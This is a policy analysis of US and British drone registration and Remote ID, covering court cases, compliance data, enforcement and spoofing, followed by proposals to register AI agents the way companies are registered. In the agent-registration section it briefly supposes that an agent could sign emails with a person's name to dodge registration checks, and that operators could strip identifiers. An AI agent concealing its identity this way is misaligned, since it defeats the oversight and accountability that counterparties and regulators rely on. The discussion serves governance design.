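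The rule covers drones and model aircraft that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. The owner gives a name, a physical address and an email address, pays $5, and receives a number to display on the aircraft. The owner must renew the registration every three years. The FAA has charged $5 to register an aircraft, whether a small propeller plane or an airliner, since 1966. Nobody the panel interviewed thought the fee discouraged drone owners from registering.

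A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone. Commercial operators, which for the FAA include government and most other non-recreational users, must register each drone separately. The hobby register is therefore a record of people, while the commercial register is a record of things. Hobbyists must now also list the serial numbers of equipment that broadcasts an identifier in flight, but one registration still covers all their drones.

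Someone who flies a drone of less than 250 grams purely for fun does not have to register. Many people now fly drones this light. The best evidence is *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The study used radio sensors at five locations in Indiana and Florida. The model detected most often was the Mini 4 Pro, a 249-gram drone made by DJI, the dominant manufacturer. About 32 percent of the drones whose weight could be established were in this lightest class. Light drones are also cheaper and easier to carry, so the threshold does not fully explain their popularity, but the weight of 249 grams is unlikely to be a coincidence. If a rule for agents had a threshold for capability or running time, developers would probably build products that fell just below it.

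### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule soon after it appeared. He argued that it violated a 2012 act of Congress under which the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft".

The FAA replied that older statutes already required all aircraft to be registered, and that the rule served the 2012 law's purpose of improving aviation safety. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments on 19 May 2017. According to Lawfare, the judges held that the rule was a new scheme, not just enforcement of an old duty, because it brought in new requirements, fees and penalties. On safety, Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress was free to change the 2012 law, but he took no position on whether it should. According to Justia's *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the court struck down the rule only for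 model aircraft, and it rejected Taylor's separate challenge to flight restrictions around Washington because he had filed it too late. Commercial operators still had to register.

About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by then, according to *That Won't Fly*, a note on the case by the law firm Kelley Drye. JD Supra's legal commentary *A Simple Case of Statutory Interpretation* argued that the statute's plain wording made it unlikely that the FAA could revive the rule for hobbyists. Congress instead revived it in December 2017, through a clause in the annual defence bill that, as Rupprecht Law quotes it, "restored to effect" the parts the court had struck down. The following year, Congress also repealed the 2012 restriction.

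Hobbyists were therefore free of the duty for about seven months. The court considered who had the power to impose registration, not whether making hobbyists register was fair or useful. For agents, the case shows only that a regulator should check that the legislature has allowed it to register private people before it tries to do so.

### Registered drones and drones in use

The register passed one million entries shortly after Congress restored the rule, and the Flight Safety Foundation attributes 878,000 of them to hobbyists. The table gives two more recent sets of figures, the first from DroneXL (2022), a drone news site that reprinted the FAA's count, and the second from the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025).

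| | March 2022 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones | 321,370 | 453,635 |
| Recreational flyers | 529,820 | 371,334 |
| Paper registrations | 3,504 | 12,544 |
| Total | 854,694 | 837,513 |

The total that the FAA labels "drones registered" counts both drones and people. It stayed nearly flat because commercial entries rose by 41 percent while recreational entries fell by 30 percent.

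The decline in hobby registrations is hard to interpret. In a 2026 supplement to its aviation forecast, the FAA reports that an average of 4,782 new hobbyists registered each month in 2025, while 7,689 cancelled or let their registration expire. The agency attributes this to many people buying drones during the pandemic and later losing interest. This is plausible, and drone imports have fallen too. But hobbyists who keep flying without renewing look the same in the register as those who have stopped flying, so some of the decline could be falling compliance.

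Older figures are even less reliable. The FAA told Congress that more than two million owners had registered by January 2021. *American drone registration decline* (Rupprecht, 2021) compiled the agency's published totals and found that they fell by more than half after that. Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer who had taken part in the challenge to the rule, concluded that the FAA had been counting every drone ever registered and accused it of dishonesty. Some of the drop may also have an innocent explanation, because registrations last three years and many may have expired around December 2020, three years after the rule was restored.

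The FAA's estimates of drones in use are the closest official figures for the number bound by the rule. For hobbyists in 2025, the estimates range from 410,000 to 1.93 million drones, with a central figure of 1.55 million. The high estimate assumes that everyone who ever registered still flies. The low estimate counts only current registrations and assumes 1.16 drones for each. For the central estimate, the FAA asks registered operators how many drones they fly and multiplies the average by the number of registered hobbyists.

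The estimated number of hobbyist drones depends heavily on the average number of drones per registered operator. In 2016 the FAA's head, Michael Huerta, put that average at 1.5, according to The Robot Report. The 2025 survey found an average of about 3.0, excluding drones too light or too heavy for the rule. With 323,079 registered hobbyists at the end of 2025, an average of 1.16 gives about 375,000 drones, 1.5 gives 485,000 and 3.0 gives 970,000. The FAA says that applying the survey averages gives 1.59 million, which does not follow from an average of 3.0. The agency may have used another survey figure in its document, 4.9 drones per operator, which gives roughly that total. Only 22 percent of the people invited answered the survey, and keen flyers were probably more likely to reply.

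However, none of these estimates can show how many people are breaking the rule, because all of them start from the register. One registration can cover a dozen drones, so dividing 323,079 by 1.55 million, which gives about a fifth, does not show what share of hobby drones are legal. The result would still be about a fifth if every hobbyist in the country had registered.

In its 2020 study, the panel estimated that up to 200,000 drones were unregistered, when the register had about 1.56 million entries. Taken at face value, these figures imply a compliance rate of at least 89 percent. But the entries included 1.1 million hobbyists, who may have owned several drones each, and, if Rupprecht is right, a great many lapsed registrations. If half the entries had lapsed, the rate would fall to about 80 percent. Both rates are far better than anything the auditors found for CB, but they depend on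 the 200,000 estimate, which the panel gave only as an upper limit.

The ASSURE study's section "Estimated Registration Rates" does not give a registration rate. It reproduces the FAA's forecasts of fleet size and compares them with trends in pilot certificates, registrations and approvals to fly near airports. It projects from these that the hobby fleet will stay roughly flat and that commercial use will keep growing. The study cautions that its indicators miss many flights, including those at fixed hobby sites, and that the FAA seems to have changed how it counted registrations after December 2022. It suggests comparing the drone models that sensors detect with those that owners register, which would be a real test of registration rates, but does not make the comparison.

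The forecasts they relied on have since changed a good deal. The 2024 forecast was for about 1.03 million commercial drones in 2025. The FAA now gives 424,516 for that year, mainly because it now counts only drones with an active registration. The compliance rate would have been about 41 percent under the old figure but is 100 percent by definition under the new one.

ASSURE's sensors did provide one crude independent check. Around Terre Haute, Indiana, they detected 120 different drones over a year, and the postcode where the sensor stood had 15 registrations. Near Daytona Beach, Florida, they detected 145 drones, and the postcode had 838 registrations. These figures aren't reliable evidence of mass evasion around Terre Haute or near-perfect compliance near Daytona Beach, because the sensors could detect drones several miles outside the postcode and owners often fly away from home. A university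 in Daytona Beach also trains drone pilots, which the researchers think explains most of the registrations there. The sensors detected only drones that broadcast an identifier, so they would have missed many of the drones whose owners ignore the FAA's rules.

### Penalties and enforcement

A person who fails to register a drone can in theory go to prison, and when the rule was new the penalties included up to three years' imprisonment, according to *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. In practice, the FAA generally explains the requirements to anyone it finds flying an unregistered drone. It reserves fines for what it calls high-profile situations, such as a drone interfering with a crewed aircraft or flying over a large crowd, so a person who is fined has usually done something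 worse than failing to register.

It is unclear how many people the FAA has fined. In 2018 Congress told it to develop measures of the number of enforcement actions and the level of compliance. In its 2021 response, the FAA described the databases in which it records investigations but did not give the number of actions. For compliance, it pointed to its weekly count of registrations, reasoning that each one is an act of compliance, but that count doesn't show how many people failed to register. The panel had found that the agency did not track non-compliance and urged it to publish the trend. The FAA agreed only in part and put off publishing until drones were broadcasting identifiers, which it expected to make violations much easier to detect.

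The register also seems to have been of little use for finding offenders. The panel judged it "ineffective" at connecting a drone to its owner, which was one of the main reasons for creating it. The registration number is legible only up close, so it helps mostly after a drone has crashed or been seized. At the time, police also had to go through the FAA's liaison agents to consult the register, though the FAA promised them direct online access from October 2021.

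Even a successful search of the register may not show who was flying the drone. The FAA notes that commercial registrations cluster in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, and thinks that many of these companies fly their drones in other states. The register still gives an investigator a legal person to contact, which may be enough for a fine or a lawsuit.

The panel suggested a more forceful measure: manufacturers would install a software lock that kept a drone on the ground until its owner confirmed that they had registered and passed a safety test. This would have given registration a practical benefit that the CB licence lacked. The lock would have been weak, because owners only had to say that they had done both. The FAA declined to require it, saying that this would need new regulations, and left manufacturers to adopt such locks voluntarily. It did agree that packaging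 should include information about the duty to register.

### Operators and flyers in Britain

Britain separates the person responsible for a drone from the person flying it. The person or organisation responsible must register for an Operator ID, which lasts 12 months, and label the drone with it. Whoever flies the drone must pass a theory test to get a Flyer ID, which lasts five years. The Countryside Alliance, a rural campaign group, notes in its guidance that the two are often, but not always, the same person. A parent could be the registered operator of a drone that a teenager flies, and a company could be the operator for a dozen employees.

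The thresholds are lower than in the United States. Since 1 January 2026, anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more has needed a Flyer ID, down from 250 grams. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that this could affect up to 500,000 people. The Flyer ID test is free and online. According to the authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*, the operator of a drone between 100 and 250 grams must register for an Operator ID if the drone has a camera, but registration is optional if it does not. Above 250 grams, registration is compulsory with or without a camera.

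The camera rule makes sense if the aim is to protect privacy as well as prevent injuries, since a 150-gram drone is unlikely to hurt anyone badly but can film a neighbour's garden. The American threshold does not address this kind of harm. The same choice would come up for agents, where a rule could depend on how capable the agent is or on what it can access, such as a payment account.

Compliance in Britain was poor at first. TechRound, a start-up news site, reported that when registration became compulsory in November 2019, well over half of drone owners had not registered, and up to 80,000 people might be flying illegally and risking a fine of up to £1,000. The registration website had opened only a few weeks earlier and had crashed under the demand. These figures cover only the first days of the scheme, so they are a poor guide to compliance now. They also imply that Britain had fewer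 than 160,000 drone owners in 2019. That number is hard to compare with an estimate of 500,000 people affected by one change in 2026, partly because the later estimate includes much lighter drones.

US federal law also requires every recreational flyer to pass a basic safety test, whatever their drone weighs, but the test is separate from registration. By March 2022 the FAA had issued 220,891 certificates for the test, against 529,820 registered hobbyists, so at most 42 percent of registered hobbyists had passed it. Some of the others had presumably stopped flying. By November 2025 the number of certificates had grown to 1.23 million, more than three times the number of registered hobbyists, but certificates never expire and also go to people whose drones are too light to need registration. The panel had recommended offering the test during online registration, which it considered good practice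 internationally. Britain handles both on the same website, and people who are already registering are probably more willing to take the test.

### Whether a register that few check is worth having

One argument for the American register is its low cost. The FAA collected $1.25 million in registration fees in fiscal year 2019, and auditors found $725,000 in spending commitments for the related computer services. The full cost is uncertain because the agency could not separate the cost of registering drones from that of its other registration work, but it is clearly small by the standards of federal programmes.

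The register also lets the FAA email owners when a nearby wildfire or major sporting event means they should not fly. Many recreational owners think of their drones as toys and may know nothing about airspace rules, so a warning could prevent an accident that the threat of a fine would not. Huerta made a broader version of this argument in 2016, describing registration as a way to bring drone enthusiasts into the safety culture of aviation. The warnings work without anyone reading a number on a drone, and they are useful even if a fifth of owners are missing from the register.

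Critics reply that the register burdens the wrong people. The panel acknowledged that someone planning to do harm can give false details or not register, and the careless owners who most need the warnings may be the least likely to be on the mailing list. *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when the court struck down the rule, argued that the FAA did not need the hobby register because the 2012 law already let it act against anyone whose model aircraft endangered other air traffic. It also called the penalties "arbitrary and extreme". People who break the rule can face up to three years in prison but usually receive counselling, which leaves a lot to officials' discretion. The register is also a privacy risk, because it holds the home addresses of several hundred thousand people, and in 2020 the Transportation Department's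 inspector general reported that the website had insufficient security controls.

Heritage is right that the FAA had the power to punish dangerous flying without a register, but to use that power the FAA had to know who was flying the drone, and the register alone did not provide that information. The panel defended registration as a foundation for later rules and urged the FAA to move faster on broadcast identifiers.

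The drone register looks worth its small cost as a mailing list, but it was a poor investment as a means of attribution while nobody could read the registration numbers. A mailing list would be less useful for agents. An authority could use it to warn operators about a dangerous flaw in their software, but developers can often do this already through an update, so the case for registering operators would rest more heavily on attribution.

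## Remote ID for drones

Remote ID is a US rule that requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and the positions of the drone and its operator during flight. The FAA introduced it largely because nobody can read a registration number on a drone in the air. The grace period for operators ended on 16 March 2024, but nobody seems to have measured how many comply. The trade press has reported that about half of registered commercial drones broadcast, but that figure comes from counting register entries. The local police forces that congressional auditors interviewed for a 2024 report knew little about how to use the broadcasts. Drone owners object that the rule shows strangers where they are standing.

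### What a drone broadcasts

A drone covered by the rule sends a message over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth at least once a second. According to ASSURE, the message contains a unique identifier, the time, and the drone's latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity. It also contains the position of the control station, which in practice is the position of the person holding the controller. Both horizontal positions must be accurate to within 100 feet.

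Anyone in range can pick up the message with a suitable phone or tablet, but it does not contain a name. The identifier is normally a serial number, which only the FAA can match to an entry in the drone register. The FAA may then share the owner's details with police and national security officials. The serial number is thus a pseudonymous identifier, one that does not reveal a name but that a registrar can link to one. The rule also provides for a session ID, a temporary code that would replace the serial number, but GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes this as an option operators may have in the future.

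One incident in ASSURE's data shows how much a broadcast can reveal. In February 2024, a drone hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis, about 658 feet up, and fell to the ground in 8.3 seconds. The researchers used only the recorded messages to identify the drone as a DJI Mini 3, see that it had switched to emergency status, and infer that it had been trying to fly back to a point about two blocks away.

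Remote ID broadcasts have a short range. Of the messages ASSURE's receivers picked up, two-thirds came from within a mile and more than 99.5 percent from within ten miles. The company that supplied the receivers estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles in towns and 7 in the countryside. The researchers did not test reception by flying a drone at known distances, so the one-mile figure partly reflects where people flew. The rule sets no minimum range, and if no receiver is nearby, the broadcast leaves no record.

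The FAA's 2019 proposal in the Federal Register would have avoided this problem. Under it, GAO explains, drones would also have sent their data over the internet to a service provider, so people far away could have seen it. The final rule of January 2021 kept only the local broadcast. Commenters had worried about cybersecurity, and the FAA admitted that it had not anticipated many of the internet requirement's difficulties. When it dropped that requirement, it also dropped its proposed cybersecurity standards for Remote ID.

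### Three ways to comply

Most people comply by flying a drone with built-in equipment, which the FAA calls standard Remote ID. The equipment must test itself before each flight, and the drone must not be able to take off if the test fails.

An operator can instead attach a broadcast module, a small separate transmitter. The module sends the take-off location, not the operator's current position. The operator must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight. Owners can move a module from one drone to another, so its signal identifies the drone less reliably.

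The third option is to fly without any broadcast at a designated site, called an FAA-Recognized Identification Area. The drone and its operator must both stay inside it. Only schools, universities and FAA-recognised hobby organisations can apply for one, so a hobbyist with no club nearby may have no site to use.

People who build their own drones do not have to meet the requirements for manufacturers, but when they fly, they still have to use a module or go to a designated site. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a person building one drone could hardly go through the same approval process as a large manufacturer.

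The rule applies only to drones that must be registered, so it exempts the lightest hobby drones. Many of these broadcast anyway because the manufacturer built in the equipment. Police who receive such a drone's serial number might find no matching entry in the register, even though the owner has followed every rule.

The FAA gave manufacturers until 16 September 2022 to build Remote ID into their drones and said it might not penalise them for another three months. Operators had until 16 September 2023 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the FAA announced that it might not act against operators until 16 March 2024, because Remote ID modules were hard to find and it had not processed many of the applications for designated sites. ASSURE thought the postponement might lead operators to delay further, since ignoring the deadline had brought no tangible consequences.

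### What the compliance studies counted

The most widely repeated compliance figures come from ASSURE's A50 study. McNabb (2025) reported in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were "actually broadcasting" while the researchers collected data.

This claim is based on a passage in the study's executive summary, which gives figures that the FAA's policy office sent the researchers on 18 April 2025, about five months after the receivers stopped collecting data. The FAA had counted the entries in its register that listed Remote ID equipment, not broadcasts.

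| | Commercial | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 415,095 | 456,169 |
| Registrations listing Remote ID equipment | 207,665 (50%) | 139,166 (31%) |
| Of these, built-in equipment | 81% | 76% |
| Of these, add-on modules | 19% | 24% |

The share of drones that broadcast could be higher than these percentages. Someone who bought a drone with built-in equipment and never added its serial number to the register would be broadcasting but would not appear in the second row. ASSURE thinks it highly likely that the register lags behind real use. The share could also be lower. An owner can list a module and leave it at home, and a hobbyist who lists equipment for one drone may own others without any. The percentages also leave out people who never registered, who are probably less likely than average to comply with Remote ID.

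ASSURE's own fieldwork could not have measured what share of drones comply, because its receivers could detect only drones that were broadcasting. The team ran seven receivers from November 2023 to November 2024 and chose the sites partly by where it could get access. To measure compliance, it would have needed a second method, such as radar or cameras, that detects drones whether or not they broadcast.

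The fieldwork produced one sign that compliance was improving. The researchers could not match 332 of 2,524 detected drones to a known model, and they believe most of these were older drones with add-on modules. The monthly share of unidentified drones rose from less than 10 percent to almost 15 percent over the year, which suggests that more owners were adding modules to older drones.

The follow-up study, A83, is much larger but has the same limitation. DroneXL (2026) reports that the study used 166 receivers at 64 locations and data up to November 2025. The project page, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, describes the findings as preliminary and does not give a Remote ID compliance rate. In the study, drones that identified themselves often seemed to break other rules. The FAA publishes maps of the maximum heights at which it will approve flights near airports without further review. According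 to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, 58 percent of the operations compared with these maps were above the limit. Some of the operators may have had special permission, which the receivers cannot detect.

In December 2025, Jonathan Rupprecht, the aviation lawyer who had questioned the FAA's registration totals, searched the agency's traditional aircraft register, where the drones are mostly heavy ones. He looked for four manufacturers he often deals with: DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos. A valid Remote ID serial number starts with a code for the company that made the equipment. According to Rupprecht Law, 4,630 of the 7,459 drones he found had a serial number that did not start with the right code for built-in equipment. Of those, 18 had the code of a company that makes add-on modules. The other 4,612, or 61.83 percent of the total, appeared not to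 comply with Remote ID requirements.

This result is weak evidence about drones in general. Rupprecht picked the manufacturers from memory and left out the much larger online register that most owners use. His page also gives totals of 4,612, 4,630 and 4,757 for what seems to be nearly the same group, and he invites readers to check his work. Most importantly, he checked registration records, not what the drones broadcast. He believes that many owners enter the airframe's serial number by mistake, and some of their drones may be broadcasting a valid identifier. But a search of the register for that identifier would find nothing, so the mistake still defeats the purpose of the rule.

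None of the three studies shows what share of drones in the air are broadcasting. The FAA's count comes closest to a national figure, but I would treat it as a measure of how many owners have completed the paperwork.

### Built in by manufacturers or left to operators

The FAA's counts suggest that operators rarely add equipment themselves. The percentages in the table imply that about 246,000 commercial registrations listed no built-in equipment, and that about 39,000 of these (16 percent) listed a module. Among hobbyist registrations that listed no built-in equipment, about 33,000 of about 350,000 (9 percent) listed a module. In Rupprecht's much smaller sample, the share was 0.4 percent.

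These shares are probably too low, because some of the remaining owners have unlisted built-in equipment, fly only at designated sites or have stopped flying. But even if this is true of half of those remaining owners, the share with a module would be only about 27 percent for commercial registrations and 17 percent for hobbyists.

Owners have much less to do when the equipment is built in. FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* cites the FAA as saying that the vast majority of drones made since September 2022 have compliant hardware. Their owners still have to enter the right serial number in the register, but the drone broadcasts even if they don't.

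DJI's share of detections supports the same conclusion. The company made more than 96 percent of the drones detected in the A83 study, while DroneXL puts DJI's share of US sales at between 76 and 90 percent. If sales matched the number of drones in use and everyone flew equally often, a drone from another manufacturer would have been detected only about 13 to 38 percent as often as a DJI drone. Those are big assumptions, and DJI owners may fly more. But ASSURE suspected that DJI was overrepresented in its earlier data because the company had adopted built-in equipment early.

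Rupprecht concludes that the FAA should refuse certain approvals to any model without built-in Remote ID, which would make manufacturers responsible for including it. This would be easier to enforce, because the FAA would check a few dozen companies instead of several hundred thousand owners, but it would also make the system depend on those companies. DJI used to include geofencing, software that kept its drones out of restricted airspace, and then removed it. DJI cannot drop Remote ID as easily because the law requires it, but a regulator that relies on one manufacturer for nearly all its compliance is vulnerable if that manufacturer leaves the market. In December 2025 the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones, including DJI's.

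For AI agents, the closest equivalents to drone manufacturers are the companies that host models or run agents for their customers. These companies could attach an identifier to an agent's messages without the operator doing anything. People who run open-source agents on their own machines are more like people who build their own drones. Judging by the figures for modules, few of them would add an identifier just because a rule required it.

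### Police access and fines

For its 2024 report, GAO interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone industry groups, which were not a representative sample. The tribal, state and local police it contacted had little knowledge of Remote ID and said the FAA had given them no guidance on using it. One force thought the broadcasts could help but did not know how to use them.

An officer who received a drone's serial number still had to ask the FAA's liaison agents who owned the drone. The FAA had only 25 of these agents for the whole country. They also helped with drug smuggling cases, and they typically replied within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that discussed this with GAO said that having to ask the agents would significantly delay their response. Nearly 90 percent of the flights in ASSURE's study lasted less than 35 minutes, so the operator would usually have left long before the officer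 got a name.

The FAA was building a system to answer such requests automatically, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app for police that would connect to it. Neither agency had a timetable, and the FAA could not start testing its system because the app did not exist yet. Even with faster lookups, someone would still have to receive the drone's broadcast, and Homeland Security told GAO that its app would not be fully useful without an extensive network of receivers.

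Police can also use a broadcast without looking anything up, because it shows where to find the operator. In the A83 data, more than 92 percent of operations took place within half a nautical mile of the operator. An officer with a phone could often walk there before the drone landed, which may be more useful than learning the operator's name two days later.

The official enforcement figures are small. In 2024 the FAA announced $341,413 in proposed fines against 27 people, an average of about $12,600 each, in cases it had brought between October 2022 and June 2024. The largest proposed fine it described was $32,700, for someone whose improperly registered drone forced a sheriff's helicopter to abandon a search for a burglary suspect. The FAA (2026) later reported fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots in 2025.

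The cases that the FAA described involved wildfires, crowds, sports stadiums and restricted airspace, and it did not describe any of them as a failure to broadcast Remote ID. These were only examples, so someone may have been fined for failing to broadcast, but enforcing that rule has clearly not been a priority. The FAA also did not say whether Remote ID had helped it find any of the 18 operators.

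Enforcement has become stricter since then. In January 2026 the FAA ordered its staff to take legal action whenever a drone operation endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. Before that, it had often only educated careless operators who were willing to comply. In April the FAA added a fast-track settlement programme, described in the Federal Register (2026). First-time offenders have ten days to accept a reduced penalty in exchange for giving up the right to appeal. The process starts when the FAA sends the operator a notice by courier, so it speeds up only cases in which the FAA already knows who the operator is.

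### The chance of tracing one flight

Suppose that someone flies a drone illegally over a crowd and leaves before anyone finds them. To trace the flight through Remote ID, three things have to go right. The drone has to broadcast, a working receiver has to be in range, and the serial number has to match an entry in the register. The chance of success is the product of the three:

P(traced) = P(broadcasts) × P(received, if it broadcasts) × P(matched, if received)

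The table shows how quickly this product shrinks. All the inputs are assumptions. The 50 percent for broadcasting is taken from the share of commercial registrations that list equipment, and the 38 percent for matching is the share of drones that passed Rupprecht's check. The others are illustrative guesses.

| Scenario | Broadcasts (assumed) | Received (assumed) | Matched (assumed) | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
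| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| Every drone broadcasts | 100% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Receivers in most places | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Poor register entries | 50% | 20% | 38% | 4% |
| 90 percent at every step | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

With these numbers, perfect compliance by operators would only double the chance of tracing a flight, while a good network of receivers would quadruple it. Even a system that works 90 percent of the time at each step would miss more than a quarter of offenders.

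A good network would be costly. If each receiver covered a radius of one mile, a city of 300 square miles would need at least 95 of them. If each covered 3 nautical miles, the supplier's estimate for urban areas, the city would need at least eight, and more in practice because coverage areas overlap and buildings block the signal.

The chance for a deliberate offender is probably lower than the table's figure, since someone planning to break the law has a reason to switch off the broadcast. If only 20 percent of offenders broadcast, the starting figure falls from 8 percent to about 3 percent.

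Unlike a drone, an agent that emails someone or posts on a website has to send them something, so an identifier attached to the message always arrives. If the other two assumptions stayed the same, the chance of tracing an agent would be 40 percent instead of 8 percent. But the 50 percent would probably be lower for agents, because operators can easily remove an identifier from open-source software.

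### Location privacy and Brennan v. Dickson

Drone owners' main privacy objection is that anyone nearby can find them. The FAA keeps their names out of the broadcast, but someone annoyed by a drone could still follow the signal to an operator standing alone in a field with expensive equipment. A journalist filming a protest or a police operation could have more serious reasons to worry.

The position can also reveal the operator's name indirectly. In ASSURE's Indianapolis data, about 31 percent of flights started in low- or medium-density residential areas. Many of these operators were presumably at home. A position accurate to 100 feet is often enough to identify a house, and anyone could then look up who lives there.

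Supporters of the rule compare Remote ID to a car's licence plate, which everyone can see but only the authorities can link to a registered owner. The comparison works well for the serial number but less well for the operator's position. Anyone who can see a licence plate can already see where the driver is, but Remote ID reveals the position of a drone operator who may be half a mile away and out of sight.

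Tyler Brennan, a drone user who owned a racing-drone shop, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. He argued that it amounted to constant warrantless surveillance, violating the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The court ruled against him in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), holding that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone flying in the open air, or in their own location while they fly it. It also noted that the broadcast itself does not name anyone, and it rejected Brennan's complaints about how the FAA had made the rule.

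The ruling is narrow. Brennan challenged the rule as a whole, more than a year before operators had to comply, so the court had no example of the government misusing the data. It left open whether someone could later challenge a particular use, such as storing broadcasts to build a long-term record of a person's movements. Such storage is technically easy. ASSURE mentions a site near Dallas-Fort Worth airport that generated over 3.8 million detection records in nearly three years. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so the ruling does not address the objection about neighbours and thieves.

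Several changes would reduce the intrusion, each at some cost:

- Session IDs would stop strangers from linking one flight to the next, but they would still show where the operator is. Autonomy Global's *Trusted Multifaceted Remote ID*, a promotional article, describes a proposed system that combines such IDs with authentication.
- Broadcasting only the take-off location, as modules already do, would help operators who walk away after launching. It would do nothing for someone who flies from their own garden.
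- Sending the data over the internet to a service provider would allow the provider to control who sees it. But the provider would then hold a central record of flights, which hackers could steal and the government could demand.
- Encrypting the operator's position would let police read it while hiding it from everyone else. Thousands of police forces would need the keys, and a key held that widely would probably leak sooner or later.

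Encrypting only the operator's position looks like the best of these options. Bystanders could still see the drone's identifier and report it, and if the key leaked, operators would be no worse off than they are now. Encrypting the position would be harder to justify if ordinary people often needed to find the operator urgently, for example to stop a drone from flying into a helicopter's path, but they could usually call the police.

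An agent's identifier would not need to include a location, so this objection would not apply. The objection to permanent serial numbers would still apply, because websites could combine their records of what an agent had done.

### False broadcasts

The rule does not require drones to authenticate their messages. A receiver gets a serial number and coordinates but cannot verify them from the message alone. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth transmitters are cheap and programmable, so a person with modest technical skill could broadcast messages for a drone that does not exist or give a false position for a real one.

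Copied serial numbers are a more serious problem than invented ones. Drones broadcast their serial numbers openly, so anyone nearby can record one and broadcast it later from a different drone. The register would then return the name of an owner who had nothing to do with the flight. A witness may notice a cloned licence plate on the wrong model of car, but the model of a drone several hundred feet up is much harder to recognise.

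Investigators can catch a false message by taking bearings on the signal to see whether it comes from the position it gives, or by comparing the message with radar and camera footage. Most police forces are not set up to make these checks, which need extra equipment and usually have to happen during the flight.

A digital signature would make copying much harder, since a receiver could check that the message came from a device holding a particular secret key. It would not prove that the coordinates were right or stop a thief from flying a stolen drone. Without signatures, a matching serial number is a reason to contact the registered owner, but weak evidence that the owner's drone was there.

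## Proposals to register agents as companies are registered

Some legal scholars think that company registration is a better model for AI agents than the registers of radio operators and drones. A company is also an artificial actor, and the law requires a public record of its name and an address for legal papers. The idea reached legislators in 2026, when Delaware officials drafted a law that would let agents manage companies and Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill with a similar aim. All these proposals mainly concern agents that buy and sell, so it is less clear what they could do about a hobbyist's agent like MJ Rathbun.

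### A defendant and an address

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts with what a lawsuit requires. The person suing has to name a defendant and deliver papers to them, and the court must have authority over that defendant. For an individual, a home address is usually enough to meet these requirements. For a business, the company register gives the name and address of someone who must accept the papers. Contracts between strangers depend on the ability to sue, because a contract is worth little if no court can enforce it.

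An agent acting alone may not give a name or address. Hadfield borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To pass, it would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing, set prices and perhaps hire people. If it broke one of those contracts, the supplier might have no way to find out who gave the agent its instructions, so Hadfield calls suing the user the "glib answer". The agents on sale in mid-2025 did not raise this problem because users had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase, but agents that work unattended for days remove that step.

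A company is an artificial actor, but its creditors don't have to track down the shareholders, because the company register shows where to send legal papers. Hadfield wants agents to have the same kind of public, durable and traceable identification.

The register's required contents would depend on who is liable. If the law holds the user or developer liable for whatever the agent does, the register must link each agent to a person or business. If the law makes agents legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own names, the register must record each agent and its assets. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will need legal personhood for agents, for much the same reasons that companies acquired it. Tracing every transaction back to a company's individual members was expensive, and it seemed unreasonable to hold one member responsible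 for another's unforeseeable actions.

As with companies, registering an agent would provide a defendant, but not necessarily one with money. A creditor can win a case against a company with no assets and collect nothing. Hadfield accepts that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance. Such a requirement matters more for agents than for companies, since an operator could presumably have one agent register a hundred others.

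### The duty to check

Hadfield would leave much of the enforcement to the people and businesses that deal with agents. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may work in the country, and banks face them if they open an account for an unregistered business. In the same way, anyone transacting with an agent would have to verify its registration. This would spread the work across thousands of businesses and give operators a reason to register, because few people would trade with an unregistered agent.

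The duty to check also makes the register an "off-switch". When the authority revokes an agent's registration, every business that checks has to stop dealing with it, so the agent can no longer earn much, even though its software still runs.

The effect of revoking an agent's registration depends on how often businesses check it. Suppose an agent earns $10,000 a month, 80 percent of it from businesses that verify its registration at every sale. Revocation would immediately cut its income to $2,000 a month. If those businesses checked only when they opened an account, its income would not fall at first. Hadfield discusses this problem in a parallel proposal for registering advanced AI models, where buyers might have to verify a model's status each time they use it.

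A bigger problem is that the counterparty has to know it is dealing with an agent. An employer can ask every applicant for papers, but an online shop doesn't usually ask its customers whether they are human. An agent that signs its emails with a person's name would avoid the check. Businesses could prevent this by making everyone prove they are either human or a registered agent, but human customers would then lose some privacy.

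### Three tiers of registration

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, relies more on rewards. He proposes three tiers of registration, each more demanding for the operator than the one before. The table combines his summary with the fuller description in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

| Tier | What the operator provides | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An entry for the agent | A unique identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
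| Standard | The agent's function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy | Legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive |
| Full | A surety bond and agreement to a procedure for disputes | Probably easier access to insurance and to cautious counterparties |

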